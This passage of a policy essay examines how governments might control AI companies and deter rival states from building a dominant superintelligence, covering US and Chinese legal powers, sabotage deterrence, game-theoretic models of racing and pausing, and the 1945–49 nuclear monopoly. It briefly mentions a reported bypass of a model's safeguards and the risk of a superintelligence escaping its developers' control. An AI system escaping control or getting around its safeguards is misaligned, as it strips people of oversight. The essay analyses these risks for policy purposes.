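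A veto over training comes closer than control over releases to preventing a company from becoming dominant, because a company could automate its research without releasing anything. The California report's proposals would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, and order emergency shutdowns. Enforcement might depend on the businesses that own the computers. In a 2026 dispute over access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Amazon's cloud business reportedly alerted officials to a way around the model's safeguards, and The Cairo Review suggests that cloud companies may become regulators of a kind. A veto would not give a government its own AI system, which it would also want if it expected a rival to attack with AI.

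In a public-private project, officials would direct the most sensitive work and companies would carry it out. Harris and Harris would put the Department of Energy in charge because it has experience with supercomputers, security and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Most of the specialists they asked, including some in government, thought the state would be bad at running such a project day to day, so Harris and Harris would limit the department mainly to supervision, security, keeping the AI systems under control and protecting the chain of command. Private investors would pay for much of the research in return for profits from any models that were safe to sell.

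The chain of command would be hard to design. Harris and Harris suggest that several people might have to approve major decisions independently, as with nuclear weapons. But the operator of a nuclear weapon has few choices beyond where to aim and whether to launch, while someone typing instructions to an AI system can ask for almost anything. A second person's approval would add little unless that person understood the request. Secrecy makes this harder because it limits how many people know about each decision.

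Full state ownership of an AI developer removes private shareholders and their managers from control. It does not by itself keep out spies, as Soviet espionage against the Manhattan Project showed, or ensure that the system obeys elected officials. All three aims depend on who holds the model's weights, who can change them and whose instructions the system follows. A state that owns the developer can demand control over these matters, but it could also get most of that control through contracts or legislation.

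### What American law allows

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept orders for national defence and fill them before any others. The president can also direct scarce materials, services and facilities to particular uses, spend or lend money to expand production, and demand information about an industry. President Biden used the Act in 2023 to make developers of powerful models report their safety tests and large computing clusters.

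With these powers, a government project could put its orders for chips and computing time ahead of every commercial customer's. But the Act does not let the president take a company's shares, replace its executives or ban its products. It is unclear whether an order could make a company supply something it has never sold, such as a model retrained without its usual restrictions. The original Act included a power to requisition property, which Congress let lapse in 1953. Congress has to renew most of the remaining powers every few years.

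That power was still in force in 1952, when President Truman seized steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. But his government admitted that it had not met the conditions in the laws on taking property, and claimed power under the Constitution instead. The Supreme Court ruled against him. Another law lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses a military order, but only during war or when war is imminent, and its wording suits factories better than AI companies.

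Even a lawful seizure would require fair payment under the Fifth Amendment. At Anthropic's November valuation, a 51 per cent stake would cost about $660 billion. Harris and Harris put the $300 billion that the largest cloud companies expected to spend on infrastructure in 2025 at almost a fifth of federal discretionary spending, the part of the budget that Congress sets each year. On that basis, a majority stake in Anthropic alone would cost about two-fifths of discretionary spending.

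Other laws give officials some indirect control. Export controls can bar foreigners from using a model, and a company that cannot tell which of its users are foreign might have to close the model to everyone. The government can classify research that companies do for it, so it can also use contracts to impose secrecy.

*Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* is right that officials already have extensive powers, but in peacetime they would probably need authorization from Congress to take ownership. Some legislators have considered this, and a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence.

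Officials can also get results without legal powers. AI executives reportedly believe that the government expects early access to their models, even though the June order makes such access voluntary. The president has no general power to choose the head of a private company, yet thezvi's *AI #196* reports that President Trump intervened in November 2026 to reinstate Jensen Huang at the chipmaker Nvidia after the stock market fell.

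### How China directs its companies

China's government has less need to own AI companies, because it has many other ways to direct them. The Cairo Review lists party channels, cybersecurity reviews, data rules, compulsory registration of models, state purchasing and control over computing power. Harris and Harris cite reports that DeepSeek, a private Chinese developer, told certain employees to hand in their passports, that local governments phoned recruiters who had tried to hire its staff, and that potential investors had to go through the provincial Communist Party committee first. These measures help keep researchers and their knowledge in the country without state ownership.

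Similar pressure could stop a Chinese company from building its own power. A Chinese chief executive could hardly expect a court to protect him from the party, whereas an American one might win a case against the president. This makes the domestic half of the fourth premise, that taking control is feasible and serves the government, easier to accept for China, at least on feasibility.

Seizing AI companies might not serve Beijing, because the most important Chinese developers depend on young engineers, open research networks and commercial competition. A company that answered mainly to bureaucrats might lose its best people and fall behind, even with privileged access to state computers. The Cairo Review predicts that Beijing will keep steering these companies from outside. State-owned firms would build large computing centres and place orders, while officials would set technical standards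 and require evaluations.

Beijing might take harder measures during a war over Taiwan, after a serious accident, if an important company resisted guidance, or if companies moved too much of their computing abroad. It might also do so if an American company crossed a dangerous threshold while China still depended on private firms with other priorities. Only this case resembles fear of a foreign singleton. Even then, officials would probably try tighter licensing and more party involvement before taking ownership, according to The Cairo Review.

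### Three accounts of what Washington will do

Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He compares official attitudes to AI with those to Covid in February 2020, when hardly anyone in power took the disease seriously. Within weeks the country had shut down, and Congress had approved spending worth more than 10 per cent of national output. The American atomic bomb project also started slowly. The physicist Enrico Fermi at first received only $6,000 for his research, and the full-scale effort began in December 1941, months after Britain had concluded that a bomb was inevitable.

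Aschenbrenner expects frightening demonstrations of AI, and perhaps the discovery of Chinese spies in American companies, to change minds in Washington around 2026 or 2027. He then expects the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He predicts an intelligence explosion in 2028 or 2029 and superintelligence by 2030. He thinks this could happen without literal nationalisation, since the companies could form a joint venture with the government or work for the Pentagon as Boeing does.

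His reasons are similar to fear of a singleton. He thinks a lead of months could decide a war and that China will steal whatever private companies develop. He also thinks the head of a private company with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the US government. In his view, regulation might work if AI advanced slowly, but not during an intelligence explosion, when the situation could change every week.

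By late November 2026 the companies were still competitors, and Anthropic had just sold shares to the public. The June order had not set up a licensing system. According to Novak's *DOJ Launches 'Super Intelligence' Task Force Because Apparently We're Still Doing This*, the attorney general said that month that development would "continue to be powered by American innovators". Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to the end of 2028, so it could still prove correct, and some of the early signs he described have appeared. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because of its hacking abilities, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, has reportedly used it to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

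The forecast could be hard to judge even in 2028, because a close defence contract might count as a project. A merger of the leading companies under one chain of command would clearly confirm the forecast. Several competing companies each selling AI to the Pentagon would fit the soft nationalisation forecast better.

According to that 2024 forecast, full consolidation is unlikely. The industry had attracted more than $1 trillion of private money, and companies such as Google and Microsoft had built their long-term strategies around AI. Taking over their AI laboratories would ruin those strategies, provoke enormous legal resistance and end the competition that many officials credit for the American lead. The government is instead expected to use one lever at a time as new concerns arise, and to try full ownership only as a last resort. The forecast lists 13 groups of levers, including reporting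 rules, permanent government liaisons, limits on researchers' travel and public control of computing clusters.

Three imaginary crises illustrate different forms of state control. In 2027, China and Saudi Arabia lure away top American researchers, and the US government restricts where they can work and places liaisons in the companies. In 2029, American spies learn of Chinese drone swarms that can fight without human direction, and the government adds security clearances, board seats and compulsory military work. It does not buy a company outright until 2035, when it acquires a biotechnology start-up whose AI makes it easy to design viruses as weapons.

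Events up to November 2026 fit this forecast better than Aschenbrenner's. Washington had moved from reporting requirements to early access, restrictions on a particular model and talk of public shareholdings. The Cairo Review concludes that soft nationalisation is already under way. But in the forecast, officials choose suitable combinations of levers. In the Fable 5 dispute, several agencies appear to have improvised, and it was unclear who had the authority to decide. The forecast also covers only the federal government, and California may act first.

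The forecast of soft nationalisation is easy to confirm, because almost any new rule counts as a lever of government control. It would clearly be wrong if Washington suddenly merged the companies or gave up the powers it had acquired. The disagreement with Aschenbrenner is largely about speed. Using these levers one at a time works only if officials have time to see what each one does, and they might not have that time during an intelligence explosion.

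Harris and Harris focus on what a government project would need to succeed, and conclude that existing companies and data centres are not ready. A former special forces operator told them he could disable a key part of a $2 billion data centre for under $20,000, and the facility's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months. Protection against this attack would cost a few hundred thousand dollars, but other weaknesses are harder to fix. Preventing theft also depends on preventing sabotage, because a country that loses its best-protected data centre has to stop work or move to a less secure one.

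Some of their interviewees, including former NSA officers, expected China to wait until an American company was close to superintelligence, then steal its model and sabotage its equipment. In the Fable 5 dispute, the government's stated concern was instead a way to bypass the model's safeguards, which better protection of the weights would not have fixed. The dispute does not refute the interviewees' prediction, because by their reasoning China has no need to strike until an American company is nearly finished. A company also might not notice that someone had copied its model.

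### What control costs

Delay is a serious problem for a government that wants control to stay ahead of a rival. According to Harris and Harris, several teams have preliminarily concluded that existing data centres could not be made secure enough. If they are right, a project would need new buildings, and some of the parts have waiting lists of several years. Epoch AI's data suggested a gap of roughly six months between the best American and Chinese models, so even a short interruption could use up much of the lead.

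Whether security measures are worth the delay depends on the risk of theft. Suppose a country has a six-month lead and a 50 per cent chance of losing all of it to theft. Its lead then averages three months. If security measures slow the country by two months but cut the chance of theft to 10 per cent, the average rises to 3.6 months (4 × 0.9), so they are worthwhile. If they slow it by three months, the average falls to 2.7 months, and the country would do better without them.

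Strict security would also drive away staff. A senior researcher told Harris and Harris that well over half of researchers at leading American AI companies were born abroad, and that many employees were Chinese citizens. Some would fail the government's checks and might take their knowledge to a competitor. Others might not want to leave San Francisco for a remote site under constant surveillance, although Harris and Harris expect many to accept it because they see their work as a calling. Losing staff would matter less once AI systems did most of the research, so a takeover might disrupt research less if the government waited. But by then the company's leaders would also depend less on employees who could refuse to help them.

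A government that took over an AI company would still need chips and data centres belonging to others. Taiwan supplies advanced chips, and one Taiwanese firm, ASPEED, makes about 70 per cent of the small controllers that supervise servers. Most electrical substations contain Chinese parts. The Defense Production Act could make American suppliers fill the government's orders first, but it could not force a foreign factory to deliver. Investors might also refuse to pay for the next data centre if they expected the state to seize it. Partly for this reason, Harris and Harris would let investors keep some of the profits.

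A large project would also alarm rivals. Everyone Harris and Harris asked agreed that its electricity use would be impossible to hide. They expect China to speed up its own programme and try to disrupt the American one, but doubt that the project would make things much worse, because they think China may already be pushing about as hard as it can. The Cairo Review, however, describes Chinese AI as a mainly commercial industry and finds no evidence that its leading developers are deeply involved in military work. If that is right, Beijing could do much more, and might do so in response to an American project.

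Milder forms of control can have the same effect. Chinese analysts already treat the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and the presence of Anthropic engineers at the NSA, as proof that Washington will not let a company's principles get in the way of national security. American analysts often assume that China has effectively nationalised its AI developers. Each government may therefore tighten control over its own companies because it believes the other has already done so. Foreign customers may also turn to open-weight Chinese models if they think Washington could cut off their access to American ones.

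Outsiders can't easily tell whether a government wants control of AI to prevent accidents or to win. Publishing safety test results might reassure a rival, but it would also show the rival how far ahead or behind it was.

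## Stopping a rival: sabotage, attack or agreement

A government could control every AI company on its territory and still end up under a foreign singleton. To prevent this, it would have to win the race, disable the rival's project, or persuade the rival to stop. Bostrom expected powerful states to use theft, threats or conquest against foreign projects. But fighting a nuclear power could easily do more harm than it prevented, and both sides would usually be better off settling. Research on the causes of war helps explain why they might fail to do so.

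### The commitment problem

War destroys lives and wealth, so there is nearly always some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) examines why states sometimes fight anyway. One reason is that no world court or police force makes them keep their promises. A state whose power is growing can offer its rival generous terms, but it may want to withdraw them once it is stronger, and Powell argues that it will certainly want to if the shift in power is large and fast enough. The rival foresees this and fights while it still has the strength. This can happen even if neither side misjudges the other.

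For example, suppose two states will share an income of 1 a year for ten years. The declining state has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war now. The winner takes the whole income, but the war destroys a fifth of it, leaving 8 of the original 10, so fighting is worth 0.6 × 8, or 4.8, to the declining state. If its rival will be unbeatable in a year, the most the rival can hand over before then is the first year's income, worth 1. The remaining 3.8 would have to come later, when nobody could force the rival to pay. The declining state therefore attacks, although a reliable promise would have left both better off.

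A slower shift in power need not lead to war. If the declining state's chance of winning falls only to 55 per cent, it could still fight a year later, when war would be worth 0.55 × 7.2, or about 4. The threat of a later war makes the rival keep conceding at least that much, so the rival has to add only about 0.8 in the first year. With these numbers, peace is possible as long as the declining state's chance of winning does not fall below about 53 per cent.

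Once a rival formed a singleton, other states would have no chance of stopping it. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both states would like a guarantee that the stronger one will not exploit its position, but both know the guarantee will be worthless once that state is dominant. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a LessWrong post, argues that this problem creates a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence.

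A large advantage from striking first can also make promises not to attack worthless. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon compares two states in this position to gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than face the other in a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. People who deal with one another repeatedly can often enforce a bargain by punishing anyone who cheats, but a gunslinger who has been shot dead can't punish the other for breaking a promise.

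Fearon expresses this as a condition, in which p is a state's chance of winning if it attacks first and q is its chance if the other side does. If the whole prize is worth 1 and war inflicts losses of a and b on the two states, no peaceful division can satisfy both when p − q > a + b. Suppose that each state has a 70 per cent chance of winning if it strikes first and 30 per cent if it strikes second, and that war inflicts a loss of 0.15 on each. Each then needs at least 0.55 of the prize to refrain from attacking, so together they need 1.1, which is more than the whole prize.

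He doubts that leaders often face such an extreme case. Even in July 1914, European leaders did not think that one side would want to attack regardless of any agreement, and they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. The example is less reassuring about AI, because nobody has lived at peace with a technology that could produce a singleton.

In Fearon's and Powell's models, only the declining state starts a war, since the rising state gains by waiting. But Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that weak but rising states have also gone to war, including Germany and Japan in the Second World War. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller suggests that a leading state that already had AGI might also attack to preserve its advantage.

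AI also differs from economic growth, the usual cause of shifts in power, because rivals could agree not to build a superintelligence, whereas a country can hardly stop growing to reassure its neighbours. Negotiating would still be difficult if each concession weakened a state for the next round, as Powell describes in disputes such as the one over the Golan Heights before the 1967 war. Similarly, a government that let its rival build another huge data centre might have less bargaining power afterwards.

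### Deterrence by sabotage

States that can't rely on each other's promises might still be deterred by threats. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states can deter one another from trying to dominate the world through AI by threatening to disable any project that attempts it. Other states have reason to interfere whether or not the rival could control its system. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

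Hendrycks and colleagues think that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) already describes relations between the leading AI powers, and that it requires no treaty as long as everyone understands it. A state could begin with spying and covert interference, then move on to open cyberattacks. If those failed, it could physically attack data centres or threaten things unrelated to AI, though Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

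For this to work, states have to notice a dangerous project in time and distinguish it from ordinary commercial services. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about fully autonomous AI research, in which perhaps 10,000 copies of an AI researcher each work 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this sped up overall progress only tenfold, a rival would make two and a half years' worth of progress in the three months a government might take to confirm the project.

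Each side also has to know what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain in advance how they would escalate, so that nobody mistakes limited interference for the start of a war. Mueller warns that an exact red line lets an opponent safely go right up to it, and that American and Russian leaders have often failed to enforce their red lines. Companies may also automate their research gradually, with no single moment that counts as crossing the line.

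The projects also have to remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues say that nobody can currently defend above-ground data centres from hypersonic missiles. Building data centres deep underground could take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and a rival could sabotage the work before it was finished. They suggest that governments agree not to build them this way, much as the superpowers limited missile defences in 1972. They would also put data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Mueller notes that the American AI industry is so large, and has so much spare capacity, that it would be hard to make it vulnerable enough to reassure a rival. The government would also need private companies to cooperate.

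Secrecy makes deterrence harder. Hendrycks and colleagues favor covert sabotage partly because developers may mistake it for an ordinary technical failure, which avoids a diplomatic crisis. But developers who blame a bug will fix it and try again. Covert sabotage can delay a project, but it deters future ones only if governments expect it. A government that suspects sabotage might also retaliate against the wrong country.

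Even a government that expects sabotage may think a project is worth the risk. If a project costs 1 and dominance is worth 20, the project is worth attempting unless sabotage succeeds at least 95 per cent of the time. If the government also expects to lose something else worth 5 whenever it is caught, the figure falls to 76 per cent. Threats against other assets would therefore make deterrence much stronger, but also make a wider war more likely. Under mutual assured destruction, by contrast, even a small chance of retaliation is frightening because a country could lose its cities.

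A state that is behind may have little to lose from sabotage. Mueller compares this to a chess player who gladly gives up a rook for the opponent's queen. If both states lost their best data centres, the follower might consider it a good exchange, so a threat to retaliate would not deter it. It might sabotage even a leader that had kept well within the agreed limits, so the leader would gain little by staying within them.

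Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades. They want states to use the time to set up inspections, and perhaps off-switches that would let several countries shut down a project together. Waiting indefinitely could be dangerous because, as Powell argues, a state may fight if permanent deterrence would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat.

A government that fears a foreign singleton also has a reason to leave its own AI industry dispersed, even if merging companies would speed up the work, because sabotage would be less likely to disable many scattered companies than one national project. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence because satellites could easily find it and China would not wait for it to succeed.

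### Three ways to avert an attack

Mueller considers the same attacks from the point of view of the country that might suffer them. He describes three strategies:

1. Protect and preempt, by hiding, strengthening or duplicating facilities, or by weakening the attacker's forces first.
2. Threaten and respond, by making an attack too costly to be worthwhile.
3. Reassure and reward, by making peace more attractive.

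Protection is expensive and may slow down the research it is meant to protect. A partial defence may achieve little, because an attacker can look for the weakest point. If an attack takes almost no resources, it may be worth trying even when it will probably fail.

Threats take less effort for a country that already has powerful armed forces. Mueller thinks American and Chinese nuclear weapons do much to discourage a large, open attack, but nobody would believe a threat of nuclear war over a minor act of sabotage. An attacker who hoped to remain anonymous would be especially hard to deter, though attacks small enough to hide may do less damage.

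Reassurance matters because desperate states sometimes take terrible risks. Mueller cites Japan's decision to go to war in 1941 and thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in AI might plausibly feel as desperate. The United States could allow more joint work between American and Chinese companies, or be more open about its plans. But reputations change slowly, and rivals pay more attention to actions than to words. Promised rewards also face the commitment problem. Mueller recommends rewards that continue only as long as both sides behave well. Such rewards would not restrain a state that expected to become a singleton, since it would soon not need them.

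The strategies can undermine one another. A country can't both fully protect its data centres and leave them exposed to reassure a rival, and technology it shares might help the rival attack. Mueller sees fewer drawbacks in better methods for identifying attackers and in spare capacity that lets an industry recover.

He also advises a leading country not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces. The US government has limited influence over such exaggeration, because AI companies attract investors by describing their technology as revolutionary. If foreign officials believe those claims, the companies may put their own data centres in greater danger, even if they have built nothing that could dominate the world.

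### The race as a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual reasons for racing to build superintelligence are also reasons not to, because they imply that a race would be extremely dangerous. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give the first state to develop it a decisive military advantage, that other governments know this, and that states act mainly to protect their own security. Katzke and Futerman accept these assumptions for the sake of argument.

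The first danger is war. If superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence, China and Russia would see an American project to build it as a threat to their existence. They might then risk a limited attack rather than accept permanent insecurity. The United States could avoid this danger only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, did not know how close it was to success, or expected to win themselves. The first possibility contradicts the case for racing, and the second is unlikely because large projects are hard to hide. The third requires a race so close that the United States would have no time for safety.

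Katzke and Futerman also think that racing makes loss of control more likely. A decisive advantage over every other army and AI system would probably require extremely rapid progress, which would leave very little time to work out how to control the system. If developers did keep control, the few people in charge could use the system against their own country, so an American victory might destroy the democracy it was meant to protect.

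They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The paper's table gives these last two payoffs the other way round, but that would make restraint the better choice in every case and contradict the text.)

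If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, holding back is worth 10q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. The state should therefore hold back if q is more than one-ninth, or about 11 per cent. Katzke and Futerman argue that checks on compliance could be far from perfect and still be enough, because mutual restraint is so much better than a race.

But a state may think that being left behind is much worse than a race. If it values being left behind at −20 instead of 0, it must be more than 72 per cent confident that its rival will hold back before it does the same. Fear of a foreign singleton could therefore prevent an agreement even if neither government wanted to create a singleton.

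Another of their examples also requires a lot of confidence. The United States thinks its own superintelligence would have a 10 per cent chance of escaping control. It also thinks that China has a 20 per cent chance of developing one if the United States holds back, which it considers equally disastrous whether or not China keeps control. The United States therefore races. An agreement would have to reduce China's chance to less than 10 per cent to change that decision, unless racing also carried a serious risk of war.

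Ambition to rule the world, the second motive Shulman and Armstrong identified, could also turn the trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. An ambitious government might value winning alone at more than 10 and race even if it fully trusted its rival. Fear leaves room for a deal because a frightened government mainly wants the other side to stop. Fearon finds it far-fetched that two states would have trouble agreeing if coordination were the only problem. If two governments understood the dangers and still failed to agree, it would be reasonable to suspect that at least one wanted to win, or that they could not check on each other.

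### When a pause would hold

The 2026 preprint by Roussel and colleagues examines when a pause on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. A safe victory is worth 1, and a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe costs both sides C. A state's expected payoff is

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C],

where s is its own level of safety and r is its rival's. Each is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, because of the 15 per cent risk of catastrophe.

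Take two equally capable states in a race for complete dominance, so that W is 1. They face little uncertainty about the technology, which the model represents by setting a parameter, σ, to 0.1. A state that races while its rival pauses then increases its chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. If C is 3, the formula gives each state these payoffs:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
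| Pause | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| Race | 0.33 | −0.03 |

Each state does best to copy the other, so both pausing and both racing are stable. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Trust. It is one of four possible "worlds" in their model:

- In Safe Harmony, both states pause.
- In Trust, each pauses if it expects the other to.
- In Preemption, both race.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses but the follower races.

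For two equal states, the formulas give Preemption when C is below about 1.6, Trust when it is between about 1.6 and 8.9, and Safe Harmony when it is higher. A pause is therefore stable only if governments think the loss from a catastrophe is at least about 1.6 times the gain from victory, both measured relative to a safe defeat. Reducing the winner's advantage to 0.7, or doubling the uncertainty about the technology, lowers this requirement to about 0.8.

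An agreement between equals might fail if one of them fell behind. Suppose C is still 3, but one state has a lead of 0.2. If both pause, the follower has only a 12 per cent chance of winning. Racing raises this to 38 per cent, so the follower races. The leader still prefers to pause, because racing would make its probable victory more dangerous. This outcome is Subversion, and its total risk of catastrophe is about 6 per cent. Under a real treaty, the same lead would strongly tempt the follower to cheat, even though both sides feared a catastrophe.

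Under the model's "pause", one of the states still develops superintelligence, but safely, so it is not quite a moratorium. If two equal states paused, each would have a 50 per cent chance of total defeat, which would do little to reassure a government that feared a singleton above all.

Nobody would lose in a true moratorium, but a state that cheated would have no competition and would almost certainly win. On a scale from defeat at 0 to victory at 1, cheating would be worth 0.85 − 0.45, or 0.4, with C at 3. For the moratorium to hold, both governments would therefore have to value their present position at more than 0.4. If C were only 1, they would have to value it at more than 0.7. This would be easier for a satisfied power than for one that already felt poor or insecure.

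Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control over AI as harmful. They cite open letters from researchers, opinion polls, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. This is modest evidence, since signing a declaration is easy and the public may worry more than its leaders do. Their model also treats each country as a single actor, as they acknowledge, but a president who faces an election soon may care more about appearing to fall behind than about a catastrophe years later.

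### Checking that a rival has stopped

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that states would keep to a voluntary moratorium. Armed forces want some of the abilities it would ban, such as hacking, and each side would suspect the other of working in secret. Hendrycks and colleagues think states would break even a treaty unless others threatened force. Katzke and Futerman see less need for force, because a state that understood the dangers would want to build a superintelligence only if it thought someone else was building one. Their view is convincing only if governments expect racing to end badly for the winner.

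Inspections can also create risks, because inspectors who see enough to confirm that a state is complying may learn how to attack it. Katzke and Futerman attribute this trade-off to the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. It is easier to manage when military and civilian uses of a technology look different and the technology is not used throughout the economy. For example, inspectors at a nuclear power station learn little about a country's tanks and aircraft.

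In another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe think AI is one of the hardest technologies to inspect. The same software can manage deliveries or direct drones, and checking its use might require access to code, data and military plans. They therefore reject an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

Katzke and Futerman use the same theory but reach a more hopeful conclusion, because they would restrict only projects to develop superintelligence. With current methods, such a project would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. States could run military AI on computers elsewhere, so inspections would reveal less about it. This proposal is weak because companies may develop superintelligence by gradually improving ordinary products. Inspectors would then have to know what each data centre was doing as well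 as where it was. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could examine the work on site and report only whether it broke the rules, but both sides would have to trust that system.

Fast progress also makes a treaty harder to enforce, because inspectors have less time to find a secret project. If they had a 50 per cent chance of finding one in any given year, they would have an 87.5 per cent chance of finding a project that took three years, but only about a 29 per cent chance if it took six months. A treaty should therefore forbid work that comes well before an intelligence explosion, though this would mean giving up more useful technology.

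A government can't promise that its companies will stop unless it can make them obey. It would need to know who owned the largest computing clusters and what the owners were training on them, and be able to shut the clusters down. Fear of a foreign singleton could therefore lead a government to take control of AI development at home so that it could make an agreement with its rival. The rival might struggle to tell this from preparation for a race, because the same powers would be useful for both.

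### Cartels and joint projects

Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and AI companies that would make military uses of AI easier to recognise. Members could put verifiable marks in military systems, run them on special hardware, or keep them on separate networks. Similar choices have made military uses of other technologies easier to recognise. For example, American and Soviet nuclear missiles once resembled the rockets that launched spacecraft, but by the 1970s the missiles were in underground silos while space rockets still stood on open launch pads.

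The cartel would refuse advanced military AI to countries that did not follow its standards. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members export nuclear technology, similarly restricted sales to India until 2008. Companies might join because certified products sell for more, as some certified timber does, or to avoid losing customers. According to Vaynman and Volpe, American chemical firms supported a ban on chemical weapons partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year.

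A cartel like this might make ordinary military competition less dangerous, but it was not designed to prevent a singleton. In a footnote, Vaynman and Volpe say that the cartel could work only if the first state to develop AGI did not gain an advantage massive enough to eliminate its adversaries. Otherwise, the gain from cheating would be so great that nobody could risk joining. Countries outside the cartel might see it as several powerful states and companies sharing the dominance that none could achieve alone.

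Members of a joint project would build one system together instead of racing each other. Hendrycks and colleagues compare proposals for a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, to the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. They say policymakers have shown less interest in these proposals than in a national project. Mueller suggests that even a project limited to allies could reassure China if Chinese leaders thought the other members would restrain the United States.

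But members of a joint project would face the same commitment problem. The host country might seize the equipment, or a member might leave with enough knowledge to finish the work alone. They could reduce this risk by dividing essential parts of the system between countries, so that none could run it without the others. They would also need many of the same inspections as a moratorium to stop one another from starting secret national projects, and they would be even more tempted to leave as the joint project approached success.

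### When a ban becomes a singleton

An agreement that could reliably stop every superintelligence project would have to overrule the most powerful states on at least one subject, but that would not necessarily make it a singleton. States that deterred one another by sabotage would not form a singleton, because they would still make separate decisions. A treaty whose members could leave would not be one either, even if they all chose to stay.

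An international agency with its own inspectors and the power to shut down any data centre would come closer to being a singleton. If it had no say over taxes, borders or ordinary weapons, it would resemble the unobtrusive machine that Bostrom imagined. Many governments might prefer such an agency to a singleton controlled by a rival, provided no rival could take it over.

If the agency can't stop a nuclear power that expels the inspectors, the ban lasts only as long as the great powers support it. An agency that could stop one would also be powerful enough to disobey its founders on other matters. Its rules might forbid this, but the founders would have to trust whoever ran the agency to follow them, so the commitment problem would apply to the agency too.

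States could instead make the agreement slow to break, which would not require an agency stronger than its members. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw on three months' notice. A similar notice period might be far too short for an AI agreement if AI systems were speeding up research. But if a state that left needed two years to assemble enough chips and data centres, the others would have time to respond with sanctions, threats or projects of their own.

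A ban enforced by an inspection agency works best while superintelligence requires enormous amounts of computing power. If the amount halved every year, a project that needed 100,000 chips today would need about 100 in ten years. Inspectors would then have to watch ordinary businesses and universities, not just a few giant data centres. The agency would need much more power to enforce the same ban, and governments that had accepted it because it interfered so little might no longer be able to refuse it that power.

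## The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 as a test

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from its first test in July 1945 until the Soviet Union's first test in August 1949. During that time, American leaders took complete control of the technology at home, offered to hand it to an international agency, and received advice to attack the Soviet Union before it caught up. This is the closest historical parallel to a state that leads in AI, but it is only one case. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that a single large shock could have changed the outcome, so they focus more on how officials reasoned than on how things ended.

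### From fear of Germany to state ownership

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. Physicists who had fled Hitler feared that he would get a bomb first, which prompted the letter to Roosevelt that Einstein signed. Britain started the first serious bomb programme, but later ran short of resources and moved its experts into the Manhattan Project. The US government paid about $2 billion, owned the plants, and hired companies such as DuPont to build and run them.

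The fear turned out to be mistaken. By late 1944, an American intelligence mission in Europe had found that Germany was nowhere near building a bomb. The United States kept working on its own bomb anyway and first tested one ten weeks after Germany surrendered.

By then the project had other purposes. In the *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945), the army officer in charge of the project predicted that the bomb would shorten the war and that the country's future would be much safer if it kept its lead in atomic weapons. In *Groves interview Fred Freed* (1963), the transcript of a filmed interview, Groves says he saw Russia as a future enemy from soon after the project began. He was speaking after nearly two decades of Cold War, so he may have exaggerated his foresight. But his 1945 memorandum shows that a government can start a project out of fear of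 one rival and continue it to gain an advantage over all the others.

In *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*, Stimson (1947) recalled that a distinguished public servant had warned Roosevelt only four months before the first test that the atomic bomb project might be "a lemon".

Congress wrote state control into law in the Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed in August 1946. The act created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which owned all fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and nearly all the plants that produced it. Private citizens could own neither. Almost all information about weapons and fissionable material became secret by default, even if a private scientist had discovered it. Officials could no longer share this information with other countries, including Britain and Canada, which had helped develop the bomb, and Britain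 went on to build its own.

Hardly anyone in Congress argued for private control of the bomb. When the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) began its hearings in November 1945, the main dispute was whether the military or civilians should control it. Republicans and conservatives mostly wanted military oversight, while liberals wanted civilian oversight. Zaidi and Dafoe think this dispute damaged the prospects for international control because it divided politicians along party lines and used up the energy of the scientists who supported an agreement.

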